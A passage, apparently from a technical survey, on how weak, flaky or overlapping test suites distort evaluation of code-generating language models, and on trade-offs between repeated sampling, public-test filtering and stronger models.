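Brown and colleagues ran into two forms of this trouble while measuring coverage. The first was in the CodeContests test set, where 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions had at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct but its tests reject. Some tests had illegal inputs, and others accepted only one output where the problem allows several. About a quarter of Codeforces problems have more than one valid answer. For example, a problem might ask for any order of tasks in which each task comes after those it depends on, and there may be far too many such orders to list.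 Such problems need a *checker*, a program that tests whether an output satisfies the problem's conditions instead of comparing it with a stored answer. CodeContests+ and HardTests have checkers, but CodeContests does not. Brown and colleagues point out that without a checker, drawing more samples helps partly by raising the chance of producing the particular output stored in the test.

The second case was *flaky* tests, which pass on one run and fail on another with the same program. They affected 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, and even the developers' fix sometimes failed them. Two of the problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The official fixes sort the items first, but some of the model's patches did not, so they passed only when the items came out in the expected order.

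Flaky tests can inflate coverage. If each of 250 patches had an independent 1% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 92% of the time. The effect was small here, since Brown and colleagues got similar results after removing the affected problems.

Invalid tests can also make the gap between public and hidden tests look larger than it is. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had passed an original suite during a model's training and then failed an extended one. Some were wrong, but others failed because the extra tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, required a convention of the reference solution, or hit a resource limit. As the researchers refined their criteria, the share they could confirm as wrong fell from 68.8% to 47.6%. Counting every failure as an error would have overstated the number of wrong programs by a factor of two.

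### Hidden tests that repeat the public ones

In November 2026, Farrag audited a published collection of correct and faulty programs. For all 91 of its MBPP tasks, the public and hidden assertions (lines of code that raise an error if a result differs from the expected value) were identical, so comparing public with hidden test results on those tasks will always show no difference. The collection also included 40 tasks from QuixBugs, a set of short programs with planted faults, and the hidden check was empty for 34 of them.

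This mistake is easy to make with MBPP. Van der Vleuten (2023) notes in *Dr. Boot* that the benchmark's three tests per problem normally appear in the prompt, so there is no hidden set unless someone adds one, as EvalPlus did.

The same thesis found that in 89 of 1,951 APPS problems (4.6%), the examples in the problem statement matched the hidden tests exactly. All 89 were in the training half. The test half seemed less affected, although van der Vleuten only inspected it briefly. The true overlap is probably higher, because the comparison missed tests with the same content in a different format. In one training problem, the task is to find a number that occurs in a list as many times as its own value. Its only hidden test, which is also an example in the statement, is the list [2, 2, 3, 4] with the answer 2, so a function that always returned 2 would pass.

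Partial overlap between the public and hidden tests does less harm if a program must pass every hidden test, because a wrong program can still fail the ones that aren't public. But overlap distorts scores that count the share of tests passed. If three of ten hidden tests repeat public ones, a program that passes the public tests and fails the other seven hidden tests still scores 30%.

### Checks to run before believing a result

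Overlap between the public and hidden tests is the easiest thing to check. The comparison should use the parsed values of the inputs, not their text, since differences in spacing and quotation marks hide many matches. Any repeats should be removed, and the number of tests left for each problem is worth publishing. The same check can catch duplicate tasks. The 533 MBPP pairs in Farrag's collection covered only 91 distinct tasks, so one bad test could count several times.

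Running the hidden tests on a deliberately wrong program can show whether they check anything at all. In that collection, the MBPP tests put their assertions inside a function that the released code never called, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 faulty ones. After Farrag changed the code to call that function, none of the faulty programs passed.

Tests should be counted for each problem, because an average can hide problems that have only one or two. Each problem's tests should also vary in their expected outputs, and their inputs should include the largest permitted size and, where the rules allow them, empty or minimal cases. One way to measure variety is *mutation analysis*, which makes small deliberate changes to a correct program and counts how many of the altered versions the tests reject. *CodeAssay* (2026) prefers this to measuring how much of the code the tests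 execute, because execution alone is only weakly related to finding faults. Its reviewers judged the tests inadequate for 111 of 138 tasks, and strengthening them raised the number of assertions from 814 to 1,242 across the 135 audited tasks that stayed in the benchmark.

Time limits should be tested with correct programs on the machine that will run the evaluation. Farrag found that code inherited from an earlier study counted process startup time, which made many correct programs fail their own tests on a busy computer. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* treats repeated timeouts among verified-correct solutions as a sign that an input takes too long to run for a correctness test, even if it also catches a wrong program. Reporting timeouts separately from wrong answers helps readers see how much of the gap depends on the time limit.

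Evaluators should then run the suite on programs already known to be correct or wrong, starting with the correct ones, particularly if a language model wrote the tests. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), suites written by models accepted only 4% to 44% of correct solutions, mostly because they asserted the wrong answers. Keeping only the suites that accepted known-correct solutions cut false rejections to 5% or less, and those suites still rejected 83% to 100% of wrong solutions. The known-wrong programs should pass the public tests, for the reason given at the start of this section, and should not be ones the test writers used. Rejected contest submissions can be used, but wrong samples from the generator under study are better because they contain its typical mistakes.

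When many programs fail the same test, the test may be wrong or the programs may share a mistake, so someone has to read the problem statement to find out which. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes several training runs that all scored zero on the added tests because the models shared one wrong convention.

Of these checks, only reading a random sample by hand can find errors nobody anticipated. The sample should include chosen programs that failed the hidden tests as well as ones that passed. Suppose 75% pass, and the reader judges 84% of the passes and 10% of the failures to be correct. The corrected success rate is 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 65.5%. The reader also needs a category for cases that the problem statement doesn't settle. Farrag re-examined 34 HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs programs that the audit had set aside. Nineteen had real faults, four met their requirements although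 the collection listed them as faulty, and three had failed because the test expected a wrong output. For the other eight, the requirement didn't fully specify the input or the answer.

Faults are easiest to find with a specific input in mind. Farrag later tried inputs that language models had generated or had proposed while reviewing the programs, and these exposed faults in 79 of 424 programs that had passed the first audit. Many were Java translations with faults such as integer overflow, and in 29 of the 79 the only fault occurred at a numeric limit. Sample size also limits what an audit can show. If a careful reader checks 50 programs that passed and finds none wrong, the true share of wrong programs could still be as high as 6%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 programs with none found wrong.

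## Deciding how many samples to draw, and from which model

A team that wants better code can pay for a stronger model or draw more samples from the one it has. In a 2024 study, Stroebl and colleagues tested how much extra samples can help. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to choose programs and the much larger EvalPlus suites to evaluate the chosen programs.

### Unlimited samples from a weaker model

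The models ranged from small open ones such as CodeGen-6B and Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o. On HumanEval, the researchers had 200 samples per task for most models and 1,000 for Command Light, which often produced nothing that passed. On MBPP, they collected 50 per task. All samples used a temperature of 0.8.

Tasks with faulty tests were removed first. On 28 MBPP tasks, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was a bug in how the extended tests compared large numbers. Keeping those tasks would have meant counting all of these programs as wrong. After this and other exclusions, 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks remained.

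For each task, the researchers then calculated the share of survivors that were correct. By the success formula given earlier, random selection approaches this rate as the number of samples grows, so the average share over the tasks estimates a model's success rate with unlimited samples. Weak models had no survivors on some tasks, so the researchers calculated the average twice, once assuming that any later survivor would be correct and once assuming that it would be wrong.

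Samples that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, the estimated ceiling on accuracy was below the accuracy of a single GPT-4o sample, so drawing more samples could not close the gap with these tests. The difference between strong and weak models was larger on tasks with weak original tests (precision below 90%), which made up 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks.

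Wrong programs that passed the original tests also tended to be harder to read. In a separate experiment, Stroebl and colleagues told each model to follow a style rule, such as a naming convention, a line-length limit or a comment on every line. Programs that passed only the original tests broke these rules more often than programs that passed both test suites.

### Putting a price on wrong programs

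The ceiling limits the gain from more samples but does not make them harmful. To find out when more samples do harm, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct submission one point and subtracted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for each wrong one. Submitting nothing scored zero, and they ignored the cost of computation. They tested up to 200 samples per task. When a wrong submission lost four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. GPT-4o's scores changed little with more attempts, because it solved most tasks on the first.

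The earlier two-group model, with its easy and hard tasks, shows where the decline comes from. In that model, the system submits the first program that passes. The next table gives the outcomes of each attempt as a share of all tasks, and the highest price at which the attempt is still worth making.

| Attempt | First pass is correct | First pass is wrong | Break-even cost of a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
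| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 points |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6 points |

If the penalty for a wrong program is one point, the system should stop after two attempts. At four points it should make only one attempt, and at eight points it should make none. If the penalty is less than 0.6 points, it should never stop. Past the stopping point, the score falls because later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, which would lose no points if left unanswered.

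The decline therefore depends on how the user values a missing answer compared with a wrong one. A programming benchmark counts both as failures, so the score rises whenever the success rate rises, and drawing more samples never lowers it on average. A developer who would otherwise write the function by hand is closer to the situation in the experiment, because a program with a hidden bug can leave them worse off than no program at all.

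Stroebl and colleagues list several limits in their study. HumanEval and MBPP consist of small functions with human-written tests, and such tests are rarely available in deployment. They did not check whether models had seen the benchmarks in training or try other ways of making samples more varied. The best number of samples depends heavily on the cost ratio, but they have no evidence on what that ratio is in any real use. The strongest model they tested, GPT-4o, is now well behind the best available.

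### Why stronger models' mistakes pass more often

In October 2026, Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval and MBPP samples from the 2024 release and found what looks like the opposite of the original result. Wrong programs from stronger models passed the original HumanEval tests more often, with the false positive rates given earlier rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Across the 17 models, the rank correlation between ability and this rate was 0.97, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. Across ten models on MBPP, it was 0.95. Iyengar used the same programs as Stroebl and colleagues, so the reanalysis adds a second measurement but no new data.

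Iyengar describes this as a replication, but as noted earlier, what Stroebl and colleagues call the false positive rate is the false discovery rate. The following example, with 10,000 samples from each of two models, shows that one rate can fall while the other rises. It uses the two false positive rates that Iyengar measured and illustrative accuracies of 10% and 87%, and it assumes that every correct program passes the public tests.

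| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 1,000 | 8,700 |
| Wrong programs | 9,000 | 1,300 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 135 (1.5%) | 403 (31%) |
| Precision | 88.1% | 95.6% |

The stronger model's incorrect programs pass the public tests about 20 times as often as the weaker model's, but it writes far fewer incorrect programs and many more correct ones. Its false positive rate would have to reach about 90% for its passing programs to be wrong as often as the weaker model's.

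The rate is probably higher because weak models write many programs that fail on ordinary inputs, which almost any test catches, while a strong model's remaining errors tend to involve unusual inputs that short test suites leave out. The strong model's errors may also be concentrated on tasks with poor tests. Iyengar found that for reward models, which score each answer, raising the acceptance threshold for the stronger generator removed the effect. A pass/fail test has no threshold to raise, so the only fix is to add tests.

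In the example, the weaker model's precision of 88% is slightly above the stronger model's single-sample accuracy of 87%, so unlimited sampling would let the weaker model catch up. Stroebl and colleagues found that some models could not catch up. The results differ because real tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose the weaker model still averages 10%, but is right 19.9% of the time on half the tasks and 0.1% of the time on the other half. With the same false positive rate of 1.5%, the samples that pass the public tests are 94% correct on the first half and 6% correct on the second. Unlimited sampling would solve about 50% of tasks, far below 87%. Whether more samples will close the gap depends on how many tasks the model almost never solves, which a buyer can't work out from its average accuracy.

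### What newer models show

Few measurements exist for models from 2025 and 2026. Two studies from October 2026 address some of the same questions, but neither compares returning a wrong program with returning nothing.

In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) drew 50 new samples per task from several models, mainly from the 2024 Qwen2.5-Coder family. Like Stroebl and colleagues, they selected programs with the original HumanEval and MBPP tests and judged them with the extended ones. They also used LiveCodeBench with its public examples, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks call many software libraries and whose tests they split into visible and hidden parts. Among the programs that passed the selection tests, they chose the one with the highest average log-probability. If none passed, they submitted the sample with the highest log-probability.

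| Benchmark | 7B, one sample | 7B, best of 8 | 7B, best of 50 | 7B, coverage at 50 | 32B, one sample | 32B, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 82.6% | 89.4% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 85.1% | 89.3% |
| MBPP+ | 69.6% | 77.8% | 78.6% | 87.3% | 77.9% | 82.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.3% | 27.5% | 33.7% | 37.1% | 27.1% | 38.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 47.9% | 62.7% | 67.8% | 76.9% | 56.6% | 69.7% |

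When the selection rule chose one of eight programs sampled from the 7-billion-parameter model, the result matched a single sample from the 32-billion-parameter model on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench and beat it on the other two benchmarks.

This result is compatible with the earlier one because these two models are much closer in ability than Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o. The 7B model started only 2.5 points behind on HumanEval+. Other small models in the same study fell short of one 32B sample even with 50 samples. Minitron-8B, a model made by cutting down a larger one, reached 75.0% on HumanEval+ and 71.7% on MBPP+. On both benchmarks, the confidence interval for its deficit against one 32B sample excluded zero.

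The weakness of the tests still shows in the gap between coverage and the chosen programs' pass rate. On BigCodeBench, this gap shrank steadily with model size, from 10.9 points for the 3B model to 5.8 for the 32B. Coverage was about the same for all sizes, so the larger models' correct programs were easier to find. On MBPP+, the gap was also smaller for the 32B model (4.4 points) than for the 3B (9.3 points), but on LiveCodeBench it stayed between about 3 and 5 points for the 3B, 7B and 32B models.

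A sample limit that suits one benchmark can be much too low for another. With 50 samples instead of 8, Qwen3.6-27B, the newest model in the study, improved from 53.9% to 67.0% on BigCodeBench. On the two older benchmarks, it improved only from 93.6% to 93.9% (HumanEval+) and from 83.5% to 83.6% (MBPP+). Its coverage at 50 samples was 98.2% on HumanEval+ and 88.6% on MBPP+, so it had written correct programs that the original tests could not separate from wrong ones.

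*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five inexpensive reasoning models on 100 AtCoder problems each. With one sample, the models solved 419 of the 500 model-problem pairs. Choosing the sample that passed the most public examples raised the total to 450 with two samples and 453 with three. The models could already run their programs on the public examples before submitting each sample, which probably reduced the gain from selection.

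### A stronger model or more samples

In Yang and colleagues' comparison, a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, the expensive model, solved 93 of the 100 problems at an average cost of 2.8 cents per problem.

| Model | One sample: solved | One sample: cost | Two samples: solved | Two samples: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99 | 1.3 cents | 99 | 2.7 cents |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91 | 2.5 cents | 97 | 5.2 cents |
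| MiniMax M2.5 | 87 | 3.9 cents | 91 | 7.5 cents |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76 | 1.9 cents | 82 | 3.8 cents |
| GLM-5 | 66 | 10.3 cents | 81 | 21.2 cents |

A second sample let GPT-OSS-120B overtake Opus, but at nearly twice the price. With two samples, three of the other models were still less accurate than Opus and cost more. A single sample from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best choice. It cost less than every other option and solved at least as many problems. With only 100 problems, differences of a few points are uncertain, but GLM-5's costs show that a low price per token doesn't mean a low price per solved problem. A buyer should compare single samples from several models before paying for repeated samples from one.

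A provider that charges by the token charges about eight times as much for eight samples as for one. On a local machine with a single user, however, most of the time goes into moving the model's weights from memory to the processor, and samples generated together can share that work. Galanti and colleagues found that, on an Nvidia B200, generating eight parallel samples from the 7B model was 1.3 to 5.9 times faster than generating one from the 32B model and needed about a quarter of the memory. The advantage disappears when the small model needs many attempts. On LiveCodeBench, the 3B model needed 16 samples to match one from the 14B model, and generating them was slower and used more energy on two Apple laptop chips.

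Some comparisons that favour cheap models assume perfect selection. Brown and colleagues report that five DeepSeek-Coder-V2 attempts per issue solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one attempt per issue solved 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o. The DeepSeek figure is coverage, because the tests that judged the patches also picked the successful ones. One DeepSeek attempt solved 15.9%, so a real selection method would have to achieve 79% of the gain from one attempt to five to match Claude, or 59% to match GPT-4o. A repository's public tests may not select patches well enough to do that.

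The same study compared an 8B and a 70B Llama model using equal computation. The smaller model had higher coverage on two sets of math word problems and one of formal proofs. On CodeContests the larger model was nearly always the better choice, so results on one kind of task are not a reliable guide to choosing a model for another.

A team can also divide its samples between two models, but the gain is limited because models often fail on the same tasks. On a set of mathematics problems with a simulated checker, Iyengar calculated that mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B would add 5 points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. A second model is worth adding only if it does better on the tasks the first one fails.

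### When to stop and when to return nothing

If a wrong program and a missing one count equally, the system can stop sampling for a task once a sample passes the public tests, without lowering its success rate, as shown earlier. In simulations based on measured rates for CodeContests, Iyengar found that this saved 5% to 25% of the samples with little change in success. Using the saved samples on tasks with no pass yet, and choosing the model for each new sample as results came in, raised success by about half a point. But this sends the extra samples to the tasks where a pass is least reliable, which is a problem if a wrong program is worse than a missing one.

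If a correct program earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and returning nothing scores zero, a sample that passes the public tests is worth submitting only if its chance of being correct is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 80% for four points and 89% for eight.

The share of samples that pass gives some indication of that chance. If this share is s, the false positive rate is f and correct programs always pass, then the share of samples that are correct is

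$$p = \frac{s-f}{1-f}$$

and precision is p/s. Suppose f is 8%, close to the average that *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* measured before adding tests. If 60% of the samples pass, about 94% of the survivors are correct. If 30% pass, about 80% are correct, and if 10% pass, only about 22% are. When the pass rate is no higher than f, the survivors may all be wrong.

The number of attempts a model needs to get a first pass is also a sign of how reliable that pass is. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which deals with mathematical answers, the share of false passes rose with that number.

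Extra samples can therefore be useful as evidence even when they cannot improve the chosen program. In the two-group model, about 90% of samples pass on easy tasks and 35% on hard ones, so 20 samples are nearly always enough to tell the groups apart. If the penalty for a wrong program is four points, submitting the first program that passes, with one attempt allowed, scores about 12 points per 100 tasks, and further attempts lower the score. Drawing 20 samples and submitting a passing program only if at least 13 pass scores about 47. With a penalty of eight points, the first rule is best not used on any task, but the second still scores about 38. The low optimal number of samples reported by Stroebl and colleagues thus applies to a system that submits whatever passes first. A system that can check the pass rate before deciding whether to submit has a reason to draw more.

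This model simplifies real tasks, where the false positive rate varies from task to task. If most samples misread the task in the same way and the public tests don't catch it, the pass rate will be high but nearly all the samples that pass will be wrong. The pass rate is also only a rough estimate when there are few samples. A threshold of this kind should come from a pilot on labelled tasks, using the generator that will be used in practice. A later section explains how to run one.

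These formulas do not cover systems that show the generator its earlier test results. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a checker that is reliable on separate queries can accumulate false acceptances when a generator keeps adapting to its verdicts. The paper develops a stopping procedure for such loops that limits the false discovery rate among accepted outputs.

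Whether drawing more samples helps also depends on having real public tests. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* reports that every selection method it compared on LiveCodeBench improved with more samples when the public tests were available. Without them, some methods got worse, because a larger batch contained more wrong programs that a reward model or a faulty generated test could rank first.

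## Filtering by the public tests: what it gains and what it misses

Small choices in the script that runs samples on the public tests can cause the filter to reject correct programs. The filter's benefit depends on the number of samples, the number of submissions allowed and the tests used to evaluate the result.

### How the filter runs

Samples are untrusted code that may loop forever, use up memory or delete files, so the script should run each one in a sandbox, an isolated process with time and memory limits. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) gave programs three seconds to pass the filter's tests. When they later measured running times in more detail, programs from their two largest generators repeatedly hung a 64-core machine.

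Stopping each program at its first failure keeps testing fast. On CodeContests, one system checked 132 programs a second with one test and 121 with ten, probably because most programs failed the first test. With the full suite and a longer time limit, it checked about three a second.

The script also needs rules for comparing outputs. AlphaCode, the contest system that Li and colleagues built, ignored differences in spacing and letter case, and accepted decimal numbers within 0.00001 of the expected value. For problems with several valid answers, the researchers replaced the expected output with the one that most human solutions gave. They did the same with the public examples when they tested AlphaCode on ten finished Codeforces contests. A live competitor would not have had those solutions. The change affected about five of the 23 problems that AlphaCode solved in at least one of three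 runs, though Li and colleagues call the advantage slight.

A single public test may contain many cases. In one CodeContests problem, a program must decide whether a string consists of a shorter string written twice, and the only public test has ten strings to check. Orlanski and colleagues show a wrong solution that accepts any number of repeats, so it fails the test by answering "yes" for "aaa". Because the other nine strings don't reveal the mistake, the program would have passed if the problem setter had left out "aaa".

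When no sample passes the public tests, AlphaCode submits nothing and the problem counts as a failure. Other systems submit a program anyway, such as the one that passed the most tests. This doesn't help if every correct program passes the public tests, because then all the samples are wrong. It can help when a public test contains a mistake or accepts only one of several valid answers, provided that a wrong program is no worse for the user than no program.

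An evaluator can measure success after filtering by applying the pass@k formula to only the samples that pass the public tests. If fewer samples pass than the number of submissions allowed, the system submits all of them. Problems where no sample passes must count as failures in the average, because dropping them would leave only the easier problems.

### A million samples per problem

Li and colleagues drew a million samples for each of 117 validation problems from models of five sizes and ran every sample on its problem's public examples, which average 1.5 per problem.

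| Model size (parameters) | Problems with a survivor | Samples that pass, all problems | Samples that pass, solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 82% | 0.39% | 1.18% |
| 1 billion | 87% | 0.59% | 1.40% |
| 3 billion | 87% | 0.49% | 0.98% |
| 9 billion | 90% | 0.76% | 1.52% |
| 41 billion | 92% | 0.73% | 1.47% |

The filter removed more than 99% of the samples, but 0.73% of a million is still 7,300 programs per problem, and AlphaCode could submit only ten. With ten random survivors from the largest model, it solved 31.8% of the problems. So on about 60% of all the problems, it had survivors to submit but submitted no correct program. The model may never have written a correct program for some of these problems, while for others correct programs were among the survivors but were not submitted.

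A chart in the same paper separates these two causes by plotting the share of problems solved against the number of samples for four ways of choosing what to submit. The lowest curve, for ten samples picked at random without filtering, is flat because ten random picks from a million samples are no better than ten from a hundred. The curve for ten random samples that pass the public tests rises as more samples are drawn. Clustering the passing samples by their behaviour raises it somewhat further. The top curve is coverage, and Li and colleagues describe the gap that remains below it as large. They plot coverage without tabulating it, so an exact share of the possible gain cannot be calculated.

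The hidden tests for these problems accept many slow programs, so the 31.8% is probably too high. The Codeforces runs avoid that weakness because the contest site judged the submissions. In two of the three runs, the researchers kept submitting after the tenth attempt. AlphaCode then solved more problems, but it averaged 28.8 submissions per solved problem, compared with 2.4 under the limit of ten. One problem rated 900 for difficulty, on a scale that starts at 800, took 359 wrong submissions before a correct one. All 359 programs had passed the public examples and been ordered by clustering before they were submitted.

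### What a submission is worth after filtering

Suppose a fraction s of the samples for a task pass the public tests, including every correct sample. The filter then discards only wrong samples, so submitting n random survivors is about as good as submitting n/s random samples without the filter.

On a problem where 1.47% of samples pass the public tests, about 680 samples are enough to yield the ten that AlphaCode can submit, so most of a million samples go unused. But if only ten samples in a million pass, the system can submit all ten and loses no correct sample. Problems where very few samples pass probably explain why the largest model's solve rate kept rising under the ten-submission limit, from 16.9% with 1,000 samples to 28.2% with 100,000 and 31.8% with a million.

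The same arithmetic applies to a result in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024). Its method, PlanSearch, prompts a model for observations about a problem, combines them in different ways to form plans, and turns each plan into code. This gives more varied programs than sampling the same prompt repeatedly. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench problems from May to September 2024, 200 unfiltered PlanSearch programs solved 77.0% of problems, and 20 submissions filtered on the public examples solved 77.1%.

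The rule predicts a tenfold reduction in submissions if about one program in ten passes the examples on the problems that decide the score. The filtered figure can slightly exceed the unfiltered one because PlanSearch usually wrote 300 to 400 programs per problem, not 200. The model still had to write all the programs before filtering.

Filtering also helps a varied generator do well when only one submission is allowed. PlanSearch often lowered the success rate of a single randomly chosen program because it spread the samples over more ideas. With filtering, its single-submission score rose well above that of ordinary repeated sampling. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. A single unfiltered sample from a base model is usually worse than one from the instruction-tuned version, but with filtering, the base model's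 single-submission score was almost always higher than the tuned model's pass@1.

If nearly every sample passes the public tests, the filter has little to remove. At a pass rate of 95%, one passing sample is worth only 1.05 random samples. Such high pass rates are likely with reasoning models that run the public examples before they answer. Yang and colleagues tested five such models, which still gained from a second sample but hardly at all from a third.

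A strong model may also write correct programs that the public tests can't identify. With one sample per problem, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, solved 69.5% of the LiveCodeBench problems. With 200, it wrote at least one correct program for 90.8% of them, so a perfect selector could have gained 21 percentage points. Wang and colleagues published no filtered results for o1-mini. LiveCodeBench has fewer than three public tests per problem on average, and once a model's programs routinely pass those, choosing between the programs requires other evidence.

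### One program chosen from a thousand

Chen and colleagues used a stricter limit in their 2021 Codex experiment. For each APPS problem they drew 1,000 samples, filtered them on the examples in the problem statement, and submitted a single program. They describe APPS problems as having three examples each, though Li and colleagues found problems with two, one or none. The results, as Li and colleagues reprint them, were:

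| Difficulty | One random sample | One program after filtering | Coverage at 1,000 | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14% | 22.78% | 25.02% | 89% |
| Interview | 0.14% | 2.64% | 3.70% | 70% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 3.04% | 3.23% | 94% |

With five submissions, the filtered score on introductory problems rose to 24.52%, half a point below coverage.

By this measure the filter comes close to perfect selection, which seems to conflict with the large gap that remains for AlphaCode. The number of samples explains part of the difference. At the pass rate of AlphaCode's largest model, 1,000 samples would leave about seven that pass the public tests instead of 7,300, and if one of the seven is correct, a random pick is much more likely to find it.

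Weak hidden tests probably account for another part. In the manual check described earlier, 60% of the programs that passed the APPS tests were wrong.

As a rough calculation for the introductory problems, if 60% of the successes are false both for single samples and for filtered programs, the true rates would be 1.7% and 9.1%. True coverage is less certain, because a problem counts as covered if at least one of its 1,000 samples is correct. If coverage also shrinks by 60%, to 10.0%, the filter still achieves 89% of the possible gain. If every problem counted as covered has at least one truly correct sample, coverage stays at 25.0% and the share drops to 32%. The 60% comes from a different model and ten times as many samples, so the range from 32% to 89% only illustrates how uncertain the headline figure is.

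AlphaCode's results on APPS also look odd. Five unfiltered samples from its one-billion-parameter model solved 7.06% of the competition problems but only 5.24% of the interview problems, which are supposed to be easier. Filtering lowered some scores. Five programs chosen from 1,000 after filtering solved 14.36% of the introductory problems, while five unfiltered samples solved 17.67%. On competition problems, filtering lowered the score from 7.06% to 4.58%.

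Filtering could lower the success rate like this only if some programs passed the hidden tests but failed the examples, unless the two sets of results differ in some other way. Li and colleagues could not extract examples for some problems, but these were fewer than 2% of the total, too few to explain the whole drop. More likely, the weak hidden tests accepted wrong programs, such as ones that always print the same answer. The filter was right to reject such programs, even though the score went down. The filtered score did not pass the unfiltered one until 10,000 samples on introductory problems, when it reached 18.18%, and 50,000 on competition problems, when it reached 7.75%.

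Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022) that AlphaCode depends completely on the supplied examples and that its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100 without them. He added that human programmers could usually manage without examples. The rule above gives a hundredfold drop for a single problem with a pass rate of 1%, but over a whole benchmark the drop depends on difficulty. For one Codex submission, removing the filter divides the success rate by 5.5 on introductory problems, 19 on interview problems and about 150 on competition problems. The drop is smaller on easy problems because a random sample already has a fair chance of being correct.

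### One test, ten tests and the full suite

Orlanski and colleagues varied the number of tests. They drew 128 samples per problem from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model and calculated how often a system would succeed if it chose one program from 64 samples. The system removed failing programs using either the first test or the first ten tests in the suite, then standardized the formatting of the rest and chose the most common program text. With the full suite, it found a correct program whenever the 64 samples included one, so the last score in each row is coverage.

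| Benchmark | No tests | One test | Ten tests | Full suite | Share of gain, one test | Share of gain, ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 2.55% | 15.72% | 17.12% | 20.69% | 73% | 80% |
| HumanEval | 84.21% | 87.62% | 92.46% | 95.97% | 29% | 70% |
| MBPP | 66.36% | 76.07% | 86.06% | 90.04% | 41% | 83% |

The shares are relative to choosing the program whose exact text appears most often among the samples, not to choosing a sample at random. That baseline is strong on HumanEval, where the functions are short and often identical, and very weak on CodeContests, where the programs are long and few match exactly.

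The first test helps far more on CodeContests than on the other two benchmarks, partly because the baseline is low and probably also because of the format of contest tests. Davis noticed that in every AlphaCode problem in the paper, and every training problem Davis looked at, the input starts with the number of cases and then lists them. One contest test can therefore check several inputs, such as the ten in the string problem above, while a HumanEval test is often a single function call.

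Removing programs with syntax errors, without running any tests, left the CodeContests score at 2.55%. Removing programs that a code-checking tool flagged raised it only to 2.67%. So nearly all of the filter's benefit came from running the programs and checking their answers.

The results on CodeContests were similar for generators from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Filtering with one test achieved between 60% and 73% of the possible gain, and filtering with ten achieved between 73% and 80%. For the 7B model, going from one test to ten solved only about two more of the 165 problems. But the score rose at every model size, with the largest increase, 3.1 points, for the 14B model.

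The filter missed more correct programs at a higher temperature. At a temperature of 0.2, filtering with ten tests gave the 7B model a score of 12.09% on CodeContests, almost equal to its coverage of 12.40%. At 1.0, the filtered score was 17.12% and coverage was 20.69%. The more varied samples included more correct programs, but also more wrong ones that passed the ten tests. The higher temperature was still better because it raised the filtered score by five points.

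These shares are higher than a user should expect, because the filter's tests came from the suite that judged the result. A program that passed ten of the tests had fewer left to fail, and on a problem with ten tests or fewer, any program that passed the filter would pass the whole suite. Most users also have fewer than ten tests. CodeContests test problems have 1.7 public examples on average, so the one-test column is closer to a real contest. MBPP comes with three tests per problem. On that benchmark, filtering the 14B generator's samples with three tests gave 81.65%, ten gave 87.72% and the full suite gave 90.29%, so most of the improvement beyond three tests came from tests that the original benchmark doesn't include.

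Galanti and colleagues reported results for filtering with tests that users do have, using the 7B model of the same family. With 50 samples, their method achieved 82% of the possible gain on HumanEval+, 51% on MBPP+ and 84% on LiveCodeBench. They measured the gain relative to a single random sample and chose among the remaining samples by log-probability, so their figures are not exactly comparable with those in the table. MBPP+ has only three public tests per problem, each a simple assertion, which may explain its low figure.

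To get both speed and accuracy, a team with a large test suite and many samples can run a few tests on every sample and the full suite only on those that pass. Orlanski and colleagues suggest this as future work. They put the cost of checking 100,000 CodeContests programs at $0.69 with ten tests and $28 with the full suite, and ten tests filtered out at least 90% of the programs.

### Why most survivors can be wrong when the tests reject nearly all wrong programs

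In the CodeContests study described earlier, Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on the public examples and the full set of tests, and concluded that wrong programs rarely pass the public tests. Orlanski and colleagues report "false positive rates" of about 80% to 86% for a single CodeContests test. The two findings appear to contradict each other because they use different denominators.

Orlanski and colleagues don't define the term. If it meant the share of wrong programs that pass, one test would let through most of the wrong programs, but in their data one test removed almost 90% of the 7B model's code. Their figure must be the share of survivors that are wrong, which is the false discovery rate. They measured it with tests picked at random from the suite:

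| Generator | Survivors that are wrong, one test | Survivors that are wrong, ten tests |
|---|---|---|
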